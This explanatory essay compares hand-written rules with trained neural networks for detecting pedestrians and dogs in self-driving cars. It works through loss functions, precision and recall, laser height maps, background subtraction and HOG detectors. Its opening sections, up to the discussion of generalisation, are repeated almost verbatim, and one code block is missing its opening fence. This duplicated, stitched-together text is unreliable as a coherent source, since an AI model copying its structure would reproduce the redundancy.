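# Machine learning and conventional software: what a detector trained on pedestrians does when it meets a dog

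## What is the difference between writing a program and training one?

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer derives the method for a task from examples, instead of a programmer writing it. The Royal Society's *Machine learning* (2017), a report for general readers from Britain's academy of sciences, explains that traditional programming relies on hard-coded rules for solving a problem step by step, while a machine learning system starts with a task and a large stock of examples.

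A common illustration compares two cars built to brake when somebody steps into the road. One team of engineers writes rules for recognising a person. Another team collects photographs of people crossing roads, marks the people in them, and trains a model on the result. Both cars stop for pedestrians. In the usual telling, when a dog runs out, the car with the rules drives on because nobody wrote a rule about dogs. The trained car brakes because it has learned to recognise something broader from its photographs, a living thing moving across the road and about to get hit. On this account, written rules cover only the cases the engineers foresaw, while trained models carry over to new cases, though nobody can say beforehand exactly what they will do.

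An example from Peter Norvig, then a director of research at Google, gives the claim some support. In his talk *Creating Software with Machine Learning*, Norvig (2017) described a system that learned to caption photographs from captioned examples. Given a photograph of an elephant reflected in a car's side mirror, it produced a caption about the reflection of a dog. Dogs are much more common in photographs than elephants, and the system had not been trained on elephants in mirrors. The caption was right about the mirror and the presence of an animal but wrong about which animal, which is roughly the mix of ability and unreliability that the car story leads one to expect. But that system had learned from captions about many kinds of things, whereas a detector trained on pedestrians has learned from labels for pedestrians alone.

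### Two ways to build the same detector

A detector takes in sensor data and reports what is there and where. Suppose that earlier code has already sorted the readings of a laser scanner into separate objects. A hand-written detector could then begin like this, with numbers invented for the purpose:

```
for each object on or beside the road:
    if its height is between 1.0 and 2.1 metres
    and its width is less than 1.0 metre
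    and its speed is less than 3 metres per second:
        report "pedestrian"
```

This is conventional software, because people wrote the rules by which it decides. The engineer specifies the properties to measure, the limits, and the conclusion to draw. The computer translates the lines of code into instructions for the processor and carries them out. The program's rules about pedestrians are all in those lines, where anyone who reads code can inspect them. For example, a reader can work out without starting the car that a labrador, which stands about 60 centimetres high at the shoulder, fails the height test.

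The hard part of writing a pedestrian detector is finding lines of code that fit people and little else. Norvig said he can recognise his friends' faces but could not write down how he does it. A task like that is hard to specify. A specification states, before anyone builds the software, what it must do for every input.

The engineer who trains a detector avoids this problem by supplying answers without the reasoning behind them. Each photograph comes with labels, which are boxes drawn round people and marked "pedestrian". Everything unlabelled is background, including tarmac, parked cars, sky and any dog in the picture. The engineer also chooses the general form of the model, nowadays usually a neural network, which is a very long formula that turns the pixels of an image into boxes and scores. The formula contains adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. There may be millions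 of them, and they have no useful values before training.

The last component is the loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. Suppose the model gives a patch of an image a score *p* between 0 and 1 for "pedestrian". A common loss is −ln *p* if the patch carries the label and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is background. A score of 0.9 on a labelled person then gives a loss of about 0.11, and a score of 0.1 gives about 2.30. A score of 0.9 on an unlabelled dog also gives a loss of about 2.30, because the dog counts as background. Training changes the parameters in small steps to reduce the total loss.

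Training a detector produces a file of numbers, called weights, and nobody writes the detector's rules. In his essay *Software 2.0*, Andrej Karpathy, who formerly directed self-driving work at Tesla, wrote that people do not write weights by hand because doing so is "kind of hard (I tried)". He compared training to ordinary software production: the labelled data and the layout of the network are the source code, training does the job of a compiler (the program that turns source code into something a processor can run), and the finished network is the executable.

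A trained network's knowledge is spread through its numerical parameters. The Conversation's *The school of hard knocks* illustrated this with an Uber self-driving car that had not slowed at a junction with a blocked view. Conventional software would have a line of code telling the car to slow down when something blocks the view, whereas in a deep neural network the corresponding decision would be a complex state of the whole network.

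Engineers who train a program therefore shift most of their effort from writing rules to gathering examples. Norvig described a program that decides whether "bank" in a sentence means the side of a river or a place for money. It used no grammar rules and counted which words appear around each meaning. With a million words of text, four variants of the counting method got 80 to 85 percent of cases right. Adding more text, up to a billion words, improved accuracy more than switching variants did, and Norvig estimated that accuracy would probably level off at 95 to 97 percent.

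A trained car usually does not learn as it drives, so its parameters are the same after it meets its first dog as when it was deployed. According to the Royal Society's report, developers more commonly "freeze" a model before they deploy it and do any further training offline, so that people can check the new version before it reaches users.

### How engineers score a detector

A model with millions of parameters may fit the quirks of the examples it was trained on and fail on everything else. Engineers therefore divide their labelled photographs into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, which they set aside until training is over.

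Suppose the test photographs contain 50 people, and the detector issues 48 reports, of which 45 are correct and three mistake two shadows and a parking meter for people. Its recall, the share of the people present that it found, is 45 out of 50, or 90 percent. Its precision, the share of its reports that were correct, is 45 out of 48, or about 94 percent. A car relying on this detector could fail to brake for people it missed and brake unnecessarily for shadows. The engineer can raise recall at the expense of precision, or the reverse, by changing how high a score must be to count as a report. A lower threshold might find 49 of the 50 people but produce 70 reports in all, for a recall of 98 percent and a precision of 70 percent.

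If one of those photographs also contained an unlabeled dog and the original detector ignored it, neither figure would change. If the detector reported the dog as a pedestrian, 45 of its 49 reports would be correct, and precision would drop to about 92 percent. On this test, reacting to the dog counts as a mistake, so an engineer who picked the better-scoring of two detectors would pick the one that ignores dogs.

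Generalisation means behaving correctly on cases outside the training set, and the test set partly measures it. Norvig explained it with a straight line drawn through a handful of measurements, from which you can read off a value for a point you never measured. This works well between the measurements, but the line also gives a value for a point a hundred times further out, where the data give no assurance that it is right.

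For photographs, the training distribution corresponds to the measured stretch. It is the range and frequency of situations from which the examples came, such as daytime streets in dry weather with mostly upright adults. A stranger in a red coat who never appeared in the training set still falls well within this distribution, but a pedestrian in a blizzard may not. Test photographs often come from the same streets as the training photographs. A high score then shows that the detector can handle new strangers, but it is very little evidence of how the detector would handle blizzards, let alone dogs. I suspect part of the appeal of the car story comes from using the word "generalisation" for both the stranger and the dog.

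## What is the difference between writing a program and training one?

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer works out how to do a task from examples, instead of a programmer writing out the method. The Royal Society's *Machine learning* (2017), a report for general readers, contrasts this with traditional programming, which relies on hard-coded rules that set out how to solve a problem step by step. A machine learning system starts instead from a task and a large number of examples.

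A common illustration compares two cars that have to brake when somebody steps into the road. For one car, a team of engineers writes rules for recognising a person. For the other, a team collects photographs of people crossing roads, marks the people in them, and trains a model on the result. Both cars stop for pedestrians. In the usual telling, when a dog runs out, the car with the rules drives on because nobody wrote a rule about dogs. The trained car brakes because it has learned something broader from its pictures, namely to stop for a living thing that is moving across the road and about to get hit. On this account, written rules cover only what the engineers foresaw, while trained models carry over to new cases, though nobody can say beforehand quite what they will do.

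The claim has some support. In *Creating Software with Machine Learning*, Peter Norvig (2017), then a director of research at Google, described a system that learned to caption photographs from captioned examples. Given a photograph of an elephant in a car's side mirror, it produced a caption about the reflection of a dog. Dogs are much more common, and the system had no experience of elephants in mirrors. It could describe an unfamiliar scene, but not reliably, which is roughly what the car story would lead one to expect. But that system had learned from captions about many kinds of things, whereas a detector trained on pedestrians has learned from labels that mention only pedestrians.

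### Two ways to build the same detector

A detector takes in sensor data and reports what is there and where. Suppose that earlier code has already sorted the readings of a laser scanner into separate objects. A hand-written detector could then begin like this, with numbers invented for the purpose:

```
for each object on or beside the road:
    if its height is between 1.0 and 2.1 metres
    and its width is less than 1.0 metre
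    and its speed is less than 3 metres per second:
        report "pedestrian"
```

In conventional software, people write the rules that the program uses to make decisions. An engineer specifies which properties to measure, what limits to apply, and what conclusion to draw. The computer translates the code into instructions for the processor and carries them out. Everything the program contains about pedestrians is in that code, where anyone who reads code can inspect it. A reader can work out, without starting the car, that a labrador standing about 60 centimetres high at the shoulder fails the program's height test.

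The hard part is finding lines of code that fit people and little else. Norvig can recognise his friends' faces but said he could not write down how he does it. A task like that is hard to specify. A specification states, before anyone builds the software, what it must do for every input.

The engineer who trains a detector supplies answers without the reasoning behind them. Each photograph comes with labels, which are boxes drawn round people and marked "pedestrian". Everything unlabelled is background, including tarmac, parked cars, sky and any dog in the picture. The engineer also chooses the general form of the model, nowadays usually a neural network, which is a very long formula that turns the pixels of an image into boxes and scores. The formula contains adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. There may be millions of them, and they have no useful values before training.

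The last component is the loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. If the model gives a patch of an image a score *p* between 0 and 1 for "pedestrian", a common choice of loss is −ln *p* when the patch carries the label and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is background. A score of 0.9 on a labelled person then gives a loss of about 0.11, and a score of 0.1 on the same person gives about 2.30. An unlabelled dog counts as background, so a score of 0.9 on it also gives a loss of about 2.30. Training changes the parameters in small steps to reduce the total loss.

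Training a detector produces a file of numbers, called weights, and nobody writes the detector's rules. Andrej Karpathy, who formerly directed self-driving work at Tesla, wrote in his essay *Software 2.0* that people don't write weights by hand because it is fairly hard, as he found when he tried. In his comparison with ordinary software, the labelled data and the layout of the network are the source code, training is the compiler (the program that turns source code into something a processor can run), and the finished network is the executable.

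A trained network's knowledge is spread through its numerical parameters. The Conversation's *The school of hard knocks* illustrated this with an Uber self-driving car that had not slowed at a junction with a blocked view. Conventional software would have a line of code telling the car to slow down when something blocks its view, whereas in a deep neural network the corresponding decision would be a complex state of the network that no single line contains.

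Most of the engineer's effort therefore moves from rules to examples. Norvig described a program that decides whether "bank" in a sentence means the side of a river or a place for money. He thought that writing out the grammar and the facts about banks would have taken him forever. His program contained neither and only counted which words appear around each meaning. With a million words of text, four variants of this method got 80 to 85 percent of cases right. Adding text, up to a billion words, mattered more than the choice of variant, and Norvig put the likely ceiling at 95 to 97 percent.

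A trained car does not usually learn as it drives. According to the Royal Society, developers more commonly "freeze" a model before they deploy it and do any further training offline, so that people can check the new version before it reaches users. A frozen model's parameters stay the same on the road, so meeting one dog does not prepare the car for the next.

### How engineers score a detector

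A model with millions of parameters may fit the quirks of the examples it was trained on and fail on new ones. Engineers therefore divide their labelled photographs into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, which they hold back until training is over.

Suppose the test photographs contain 50 people. The detector makes 48 reports, of which 45 are correct and three are of other things, say two shadows and a parking meter. Its recall, the share of the people present that it found, is 45 out of 50, or 90 percent. Its precision, the share of its reports that were correct, is 45 out of 48, or about 94 percent. The engineer can trade one for the other by changing the minimum score for a report. A lower minimum might find 49 of the 50 people but produce 70 reports in all, for a recall of 98 percent and a precision of 70 percent. A car using the detector would then brake for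 more of the people in its way, but also more often for things like shadows.

If one of those photographs also contained an unlabeled dog and the original detector ignored it, neither figure would change. If the detector reported the dog as a pedestrian, 45 of its 49 reports would be correct, and precision would drop to about 92 percent. An engineer choosing between two otherwise equal detectors by these scores would therefore pick the one that ignores dogs.

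Engineers use the word "generalisation" for correct behaviour on cases that were not among the training examples. Norvig explained it with a straight line drawn through a few measurements, which gives values for points that nobody measured. The line works well between the measurements, but it also gives a value for a point a hundred times further out, and the measurements are no evidence that this value is right.

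For photographs, the training distribution corresponds to the measured stretch. It is the range and frequency of situations from which the examples came, and might consist of daytime streets in dry weather, with mostly adults, mostly upright. A stranger in a red coat who never appeared in the training set is still well within this distribution, but a pedestrian in a blizzard may be outside it. If the test photographs come from the same streets as the training photographs, a high score is good evidence that the detector can detect new strangers, but very little evidence of how it handles blizzards, let alone dogs. The car story is probably appealing partly because we use the word "generalisation" for both the stranger and the dog.

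Norvig said that image classifiers get only "very narrow corridors" of possible pictures right, and that their statistics look good because everybody takes almost exactly the same picture. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) is more hopeful about today's largest driving models. It says they generalise more robustly to novel scenes because they have learned from a vastly larger range of real situations. The two views are largely compatible, since both explain how well a model generalises by the range of its training data, and a wider range leaves fewer situations outside it.

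### The code around the detector

In a real vehicle, the detector is one part of a longer chain. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe the classical arrangement, in which perception finds and classifies objects, prediction forecasts where they will go over the next several seconds, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and braking.

Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, combines learned and conventional software. *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a version in which a learned detector, YOLO v2, locates and classifies pedestrians, vehicles and traffic signs in camera images. In the last stage, two textbook formulas from control engineering adjust acceleration, braking and steering. *Moving Forward* (2024) reports that by release 9.0, one network handles the camera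 images and another the laser readings, and a Kalman filter, a formula for merging noisy measurements into a single estimate, can combine the two.

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models*, studied how work is divided between Apollo's models and its code. According to the summary in *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), they found 28 neural networks, some of which fed their output into others. Ordinary code filtered out invalid outputs and compensated for imperfect ones. Peldszus, Knopp and colleagues (2024), in *Towards ML Integration*, say that the perception part of a robot or self-driving car can easily incorporate more than 30 learned models.

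Behaviour that seems to come from a trained model may come from the hand-written code that uses its output. If the learned detector gives a dog a score of 0.34 for "pedestrian", and a hand-written line later in the program discards everything below 0.5, the car drives on even though the detector responded to the dog. Lowering that threshold to 0.3 would make the car brake without changing any of the model's parameters.

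Some manufacturers have moved away from this arrangement. An end-to-end system is a single network, trained as a whole, that turns sensor data directly into driving commands. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, replaced everything from camera input to the car's controls with one network and eliminated thousands of lines of rule-based code. Such systems may still include some hand-written rules. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) predicts that practical end-to-end systems will likely need mechanisms that constrain or monitor the learned planner while the car is running. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) proposes a guard that checks a frozen network's commands against five written safety rules before they reach the controls. If a command breaks a rule that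 applies, the guard substitutes the nearest command that satisfies them all. Otherwise, it leaves the command unchanged. The guard is a research design and is not evidence of what Tesla or anyone else has on the road.

### Is a trained model software?

People disagree about whether the trained part is software at all. David Manheim (2024) argued in *AI Is Not Software* that it is not. He was writing about chatbots and image generators, but most of his reasons also apply to a detector. Developers choose a structure and some data, and an algorithm then produces a model made of numbers that no human chose or even looked at. The model needs software to run, but so does a video call, and nobody considers the meeting itself software. When the model gives unwanted results, its makers train it further instead of correcting an instruction.

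Commenters objected that the code that trains a model and the code that runs it are plainly software, and that producing an output from the model is just executing that code. One pointed out that a programmer could paste the weights into a program as constants. Conventional programs also contain a lot of data, and many have bugs that are hard to explain. Another commenter, more sympathetic to Manheim, thought his example of wedding photographs was a poor match for weights, because people run weights on other data, which they don't do with photographs.

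In a second post some weeks later, *Technologies and Terminology*, Manheim accepted a commenter's comparison that an AI system is software in roughly the way that a human being is chemistry. "In that sense, I was wrong," he wrote. He kept his practical point, that chemistry is seldom the right level at which to understand a person, and tried out the word "deepware" for things that people grow from data. Karpathy readily calls the weights software, but much like Manheim, he says that when a network fails in some rare case, the remedy is to add labelled examples of that case rather than rewrite the code.

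The two sides agree on nearly all the facts, and the choice of word doesn't change what the detector does when it meets a dog. It does affect where people look for the fault. If a learned detector misses a dog, the code that runs it may have done its arithmetic exactly as intended, in which case an engineer who searches that code for a faulty line won't find one.

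## How far can hand-written rules go in detecting people and dogs?

A programmer can write two kinds of rule to make a car brake in time. An appearance rule describes what a pedestrian looks like, while a geometric rule checks whether something solid is in the lane, whatever it looks like. Much of the dog story's persuasiveness depends on the assumption that hand-written software consists of appearance rules.

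Here is one rule of each kind. As before, the numbers are invented and the readings come from a laser scanner, which measures the distance to whatever its beams hit. The appearance rule is the earlier hand-written detector with its speed test replaced by a test for legs.

```
appearance rule, for each separate object:
    if its height is between 1.0 and 2.1 metres
    and its width is less than 1.0 metre
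    and its lower half divides into two legs:
        report "pedestrian"
```

geometric rule, for each small square of road in the lane:
    if the highest and lowest readings in the square
    differ by more than 0.15 metres:
        report "obstacle"
```

Five things that a car might find in its lane give these results:

| In the lane | Appearance rule | Geometric rule |
|---|---|---|
| Walking adult, 1.7 m tall | "pedestrian" | "obstacle" |
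| Person in a wheelchair, 1.3 m tall | nothing (no two legs) | "obstacle" |
| Dog, 0.6 m at the shoulder | nothing (too short) | "obstacle" |
| Plastic bag, 0.3 m high | nothing (too short) | "obstacle" |
| Speed bump, 0.1 m high | nothing (too low) | nothing (too low) |

The appearance rule misses the dog, as expected, but it also misses the wheelchair user, whom it should detect. The geometric rule detects both, even if its programmer never thought about dogs, because it tests for a property that dogs share with people, prams and fallen branches. However, it also makes the car brake for a plastic bag. Hand-written software can therefore handle cases that nobody listed if the programmer picks a broad enough property to measure, but that property may be too broad.

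### Why appearance rules failed

To detect wheelchair users, a programmer could add another rule, such as one that accepts objects between 1.1 and 1.5 metres tall with two large wheels. A parked bicycle seen from the side may pass this rule, and a wheelchair seen from the front may fail it because its wheels appear only as thin upright strips. Detecting small children requires a lower minimum height, perhaps 0.7 metres, but litter bins would then pass too. So would a Great Dane walking towards the car with only its two forelegs visible, and the program would brake for the dog because it had misclassified it as a child. Each change that finds more people also tends to find more things that are not people, so recall goes up and precision goes down.

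The line about legs is a bigger problem because it isn't code yet. A programmer still has to define which sensor readings make up a leg, which is about as hard as defining a pedestrian. A long coat hides both legs, a person standing still may seem to have one, and a shopping bag hanging at knee height may look like a third. In a camera image, the programmer would have to build the leg out of edges and the edges out of differences in brightness, which change with the sun, the trousers and the road surface.

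Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues argue in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (2012) that before anyone can write a specification, somebody has to translate an idea about the world into quantities that a sensor can measure. In their example, the designers of an airbag that should open in an accident had translated "accident" into a certain acceleration in a certain direction. In a case that came before Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2009, a pothole produced that acceleration, the airbag opened, and an accident followed. This happened without a programming error, because the translation had put potholes and crashes into the same class and the program could not tell them apart.

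The airbag's designers could state in advance what should happen at every level of acceleration, and only a narrow range of readings was ambiguous. Nobody can describe all the objects that exist in the same way. According to Spanfelner and colleagues, engineers therefore work out some distinguishing factors, collect samples, and generalise from the samples to everything else, for example with machine learning. Even thousands of hours of recorded driving cover a tiny part of what a camera might see. There is no specification for the rest, so engineers cannot judge in advance how well the system will generalise.

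*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) reviews the main safety standard for car electronics. It discusses the top-level requirement "identify pedestrians", which is easy to state and which engineers can trace to the harm it should prevent. Defining a pedestrian is harder. Salay and colleagues observe that a car moves in a human world and has to perceive human categories. Citing psychological research on how people categorize things, they argue that rules can specify such categories only in part and that examples have to supply the rest.

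Rules here are necessary and sufficient conditions for being a pedestrian. A condition is necessary if every pedestrian meets it, and sufficient if everything that meets it is a pedestrian. Two visible legs are not necessary, because a pedestrian in a wheelchair may not have them. A shop-window dummy has a human outline, so that condition is not sufficient. Programmers can keep adding conditions, but each is likely to have its own exceptions.

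A partial rule can still be useful. Salay and colleagues suggest the condition that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet (about 2.7 metres) tall. If a learned detector reports a pedestrian four metres high, ordinary code can reject it as a false alarm, perhaps a figure on a billboard. Engineers could also build the condition into training, or check whether the trained model respects it. The rule cannot find people the detector has missed, or tell a person from a dog, since dogs are also under nine feet tall. Even this generous limit isn't entirely safe, because a child on a tall parent's shoulders comes close to it.

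The argument does not conclusively rule out hand-written detectors. How people form categories does not settle what a program needs to be good enough, and Salay and colleagues write only that learning "may actually be required". The argument does fit what happens when people try to write the rules. But it applies only to programs that must decide whether something is a pedestrian, and a car that only has to avoid hitting solid things may not need to decide that.

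### Rules that look for change

Background subtraction finds objects by looking for whatever has changed in a fixed camera's view. Lopes, Lira and colleagues (2026) defend the method in *Data collection from highways*, based on a vehicle counter they built and tested between 2016 and 2018. They describe the method as class-agnostic, meaning that it finds objects without deciding what they are.

The program shrinks each video frame, turns it grey and blurs it slightly, so that electronic noise does not look like small moving objects. It also keeps an estimate of what the empty scene looks like. For each pixel, it starts from the brightness *B* in the first frame and then mixes in a little of the brightness *I* from every new frame:

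*B*(new) = (1 − *a*) × *B*(old) + *a* × *I*

Here *a* is a small number that sets how quickly the estimate adapts. The program subtracts the estimate from the current frame and marks every pixel where the difference exceeds a threshold. Next it thickens the marked patches, which joins the fragments of a single object, and traces their outlines. It discards patches of the wrong area or proportions, the only properties it checks, and draws a rectangle round each of the others.

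If a road surface has a brightness of 140 on a scale from 0 to 255 and a dark dog has a brightness of 90, the difference is 50, so a program with a threshold of 30 detects the dog. If the dog then lies down in the road, the program gradually absorbs it into the background. With *a* at 0.01, the difference shrinks by one percent per frame and falls below 30 after about 51 frames, which is less than two seconds of ordinary video. A smaller *a* keeps the dog detectable for longer, but a change in the light, such as a passing cloud, also looks like an object for longer.

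Only the size and shape limits contain the programmer's knowledge about the target. Lopes and colleagues count this as a strength, because finding a different kind of object requires changing only two or three numbers. But a counter with limits set for lorries could discard a dog. Lopes and colleagues list animal crossings and livestock on rural roads among the uses for the method, but their experiments counted only vehicles.

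In those experiments, the program counted all 51 vehicles in a 32-second clip and 2,014 of 2,352 in a 35-minute surveillance recording. It missed vehicles mainly because two that touched in the image merged into one patch, and the program had no description of a vehicle that it could use to separate them. It also treated moving shadows as objects. A dog walking close beside its owner would presumably merge with the owner in the same way, though this would hardly matter for deciding whether a car should brake.

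Lopes and colleagues concede that a trained detector does better on every measure if one exists for the class and the device has enough power to run it. They recommend background subtraction where no such detector exists, and also as a way to build one. The background-subtraction program can crop candidate objects from old footage, people can label a few thousand of the crops, and engineers can train a detector on them.

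None of this works directly from a moving car, because the whole image changes with every frame. Even when the camera is on a pole, a vibration of a few pixels disrupts the method, because every pixel then shows a slightly different part of the scene.

Laser readings make the comparison easier because they give distances. *Junior* (Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues, 2008) describes a Stanford car that came second in the 2007 Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars that the American defence research agency DARPA held in a mock town. The car's software reduced its laser data to the distance of the nearest obstacle in each direction and compared two such scans taken a moment apart. If one scan had an obstacle where the other had free space, something had moved. The software then tried many rectangles with different sizes, positions and speeds and kept those that matched the later scans.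 It usually locked on to a moving object within three sightings.

The sizes of those rectangles limited what the tracker could follow, but it did not test for wheels or legs. A running dog of suitable size would have counted as a moving object. A dog standing still looks the same in both scans, so the car needs another rule to find it.

### Maps of height

A laser scanner can also reveal an obstacle by its height. Junior's predecessor, Stanley, used this idea to win DARPA's 2005 desert race (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, *Stanley*, 2006). Stanley had five laser scanners on its roof, tilted down at the ground ahead. As the car moved, its software combined their readings into a cloud of points with known positions and heights, and divided the ground into a grid.

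A grid square counted as occupied if it contained two nearby points whose heights differed by more than a set limit. A square with readings but no such pair counted as drivable, and one without readings counted as unknown. This is essentially the geometric rule from the table, and it covers dogs as well as rocks because it depends only on height differences between nearby points.

In its plain form, the rule was not good enough to drive with. At a limit of 15 centimetres, it marked 12.6 percent of known drivable ground as an obstacle. The car's estimate of its own tilt was slightly off, sometimes by less than half a degree, but at 30 metres an error of half a degree moves a point up or down by about 26 centimetres, well over the limit. If the error changed between two passes of the laser over the same flat ground, the map showed a step in the road. Thrun and colleagues show an example in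 which such false obstacles would have forced the car off the road.

These errors grew with the time between the two readings, so the improved rule treated the measured difference in height as more uncertain when the readings were further apart in time. It reported an obstacle only when the probability that the true difference exceeded the limit was high enough.

That left several numbers to choose, including the height limit, and the team did not choose them all by hand. A person drove the car over clear ground, and the software labelled the strip under the wheels as drivable and a strip on either side as obstacle. A learning procedure then adjusted each number up or down and kept the changes that made the map match the labels better. On separate test data, the share of drivable ground wrongly marked as obstacle fell from 12.6 percent to 0.002 percent. The share of ground beside the track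 that was marked as obstacle barely changed, from 22.6 to 22.0 percent, so the software had not simply stopped reporting obstacles. That share was low from the start because much of the ground was flat. People wrote the form of the rule and the procedure tuned its numbers from examples, so the line between writing a program and training one was already a little blurred in 2005.

Junior had a better scanner, with 64 lasers on a spinning mount. Montemerlo and colleagues report that comparing heights with this scanner could find large obstacles such as pedestrians, signposts and cars, but not kerbs. Because of measurement errors, a height limit low enough to detect kerbs would have produced a great many false alarms.

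So they instead measured the gaps between the circles that neighbouring lasers trace round the car as the scanner turns. On flat ground these gaps are predictable, and anything that sticks up makes them narrower. Suppose the scanner is two metres above the ground and two neighbouring beams meet the road at 20 and 22 metres. If there is a kerb ten centimetres high just beyond the point where the nearer beam lands, the further beam hits the top of the kerb at 20.9 metres, and the gap shrinks from 2 metres to 0.9. That change of more than a metre is far easier to measure than the ten-centimetre height of the kerb.

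Another rule made the software ignore branches and bridges that the car could pass under. It discarded any point whose height above the lowest point in its square exceeded the car's height plus a margin. With these rules, the team knew of no case in the race in which Junior hit an obstacle, and false alarms had no measurable effect on its driving. That is impressive for rules that did not identify the obstacles they detected. But the course was a mock town with speeds generally limited to 30 miles an hour, so the race is little evidence of how well the same rules would handle the litter and animals of a real street.

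### Low objects and harmless ones

A car that can detect a kerb can probably detect a small dog, but detecting an object does not settle whether the car should stop. Suppose a terrier lies down in the road and is 12 centimetres high. The geometric rule in the table has a minimum height of 15 centimetres, so it misses the terrier. Lowering the minimum to 8 centimetres lets the rule detect the terrier, but it also detects speed bumps, and the car stops at every one on the street.

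In *Crash Course*, a Scientific American article from the early 2010s, Francis Govers, a designer of unmanned military vehicles, said that a car may drive over a speed bump but should not drive over a dog, "and yet they may be roughly the same size and shape".

A programmer can add more rules. Many speed bumps span the whole lane, unlike dogs, so the program could ignore any low ridge that does. But some streets have narrower humps with gaps at the sides, and the program would still brake for those. It could brake only for low objects that move, but then it would miss a sleeping terrier. It could also look up the position of every bump on a map, as long as somebody keeps the map up to date. Each of these rules helps a bit, but the programmer is soon listing cases again, which the geometric rule had seemed to make unnecessary.

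Radar has a similar problem. Spanfelner and colleagues discuss an emergency brake whose radar cannot measure height. The system might mistake a drinks can or a drain cover for a car and brake hard, risking a rear-end collision. One remedy is to react only to moving objects, but this changes the system's purpose, because the car no longer brakes for a stationary vehicle or dog. Another is to estimate how often a can will lie at an angle and distance that trigger the brake, and to accept the risk if it is small enough.

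A better sensor would fix the errors with the can and the drain cover, but Spanfelner and colleagues argue that the underlying problem would remain. Their example is the dummy car that engineers use in tests, which looks like a real car to the sensor but causes no damage when hit. The plastic bag in the table is an everyday case. The geometric rule doesn't need a definition of "pedestrian", but the car still needs a criterion for what is worth braking for. That seems to be a human category too, and height captures only part of it. Geometric rules are therefore much better for detecting that something is there than for determining whether it matters. Some present-day vehicles use them, or learned equivalents, alongside detectors that classify what they find.

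Scientific American described labelled data as the remedy. Staff at Continental, a car parts supplier, marked the most important things in recordings from millions of kilometres of driving, particularly pedestrians and other vehicles. They trained software on these labels, used it to label more recordings, and checked the results. According to the article, a car would eventually learn in this way to tell a speed bump from a dog. That would require labels for speed bumps and dogs, or at least some other reason for the software to learn the difference.

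### Measurements by hand, decisions by training

In an intermediate stage between hand-written rules and today's neural networks, people chose what a program should measure, and a learning algorithm was used to work out what the measurements meant. The best-known example is the pedestrian detector that Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs described in their 2005 paper, *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection*.

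Their program scanned an image at several scales through a window 64 pixels wide and 128 high, about the proportions of a standing person with some space around them. At each position, it checked whether the window contained a person. To do this, it divided the window into cells of 8 by 8 pixels and calculated how steeply the brightness changed at every pixel, and in which direction. It then added up the results for each cell in nine ranges of direction, giving steeper changes more weight. A cell on the side of a leg would have a high total for upright edges, and a cell on top of a shoulder would have a high total for sloping edges.

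Strong sunlight makes every edge steeper, so the program also rescaled the totals within overlapping blocks of two by two cells. The window contains 7 by 15 such blocks, and each contributes 36 numbers, for a total of 3,780. Dalal and Triggs chose all these steps themselves, after comparing many variants.

Dalal and Triggs left the last step to training. A linear support vector machine, a standard learning algorithm of the time, learned a weight for each of the 3,780 numbers from about 2,500 pictures of people, counting mirror images, and some 12,000 patches from photographs with no people in them. The program multiplied each number by its weight, added up the results and reported a person if the total passed a threshold. Dalal and Triggs then ran the detector over the photographs without people and trained it again, adding its false alarms as further examples without people.

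Programmers no longer had to define a leg. Training identified edges round the head, shoulders and feet as especially informative, and it set thousands of weights that no programmer could have balanced by hand. The resulting detector handled far more variety in clothing, lighting and background than a list of written conditions could have.

The detector would probably have given a dog a low score. Seen from the side, a dog is wider than it is tall and has a long level edge along its back, whereas the weights favoured the upright edges of a human body. Any dogs in the training photographs without people would also have served as examples of what to ignore. The designers could have lowered the threshold, but the detector would then have reported posts, tree trunks and other things with upright edges, quite possibly before it reported the dog.

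The algorithm could also only reweigh the edge directions that Dalal and Triggs had chosen to record, however many examples it received. It could not learn to use the way people move. When Dalal and Triggs added movement a year later, in work with Cordelia Schmid, they had to design another set of measurements by hand.

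## How does a detector learn from some people to recognise others?

Dalal and Triggs chose what their program measured, and training only set how much each measurement counted. In a neural network, a single training procedure sets all the parameters, which determine both what the network measures in an image and how it turns those measurements into an output.

### One step of training

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers. A colour image 640 pixels wide and 480 high contains 921,600 of them, three per pixel. The network multiplies these numbers by its parameters, adds up the results and repeats this through many layers until it produces a list of boxes, each with a score for "pedestrian". The training program pairs the boxes with the labelled people they overlap and calculates the loss, which for a detector also includes a penalty for boxes in the wrong place.

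The program then works out how much the loss would change if each parameter went up slightly. It moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose the loss rises by 0.02 for each unit of increase in some parameter. With a learning rate of 0.007, the program lowers that parameter by 0.007 × 0.02, or 0.00014. It then repeats the process with the next images.

A detector with only three parameters, *a*, *b* and *c*, is small enough to follow by hand. It receives two measurements of an object, its height divided by its width and its speed across the lane in metres per second, and computes

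*z* = *a* × ratio + *b* × speed + *c*

It turns *z* into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). If all three parameters start at zero, everything scores 0.5. The first example is a person with a ratio of 2.2 and a speed of 1.2. With the loss described earlier, the correction to *a* is the learning rate times the error in the score times the ratio. At a learning rate of 0.1, that is 0.1 × 0.5 × 2.2, so *a* rises to 0.11. In the same way, *b* rises to 0.06 and *c* to 0.05, and the person's score rises to 0.59.

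The next example is a litter bin with a ratio of 1.2 and a speed of 0. It now scores 0.55 and should score 0, so *a* falls back to about 0.045 and *c* to just below zero. *b* stays at 0.06 because the bin's speed of 0 contributed nothing to its score. After these two steps the person scores 0.54 and the bin 0.51. The difference is small but in the right direction, and repetition widens it.

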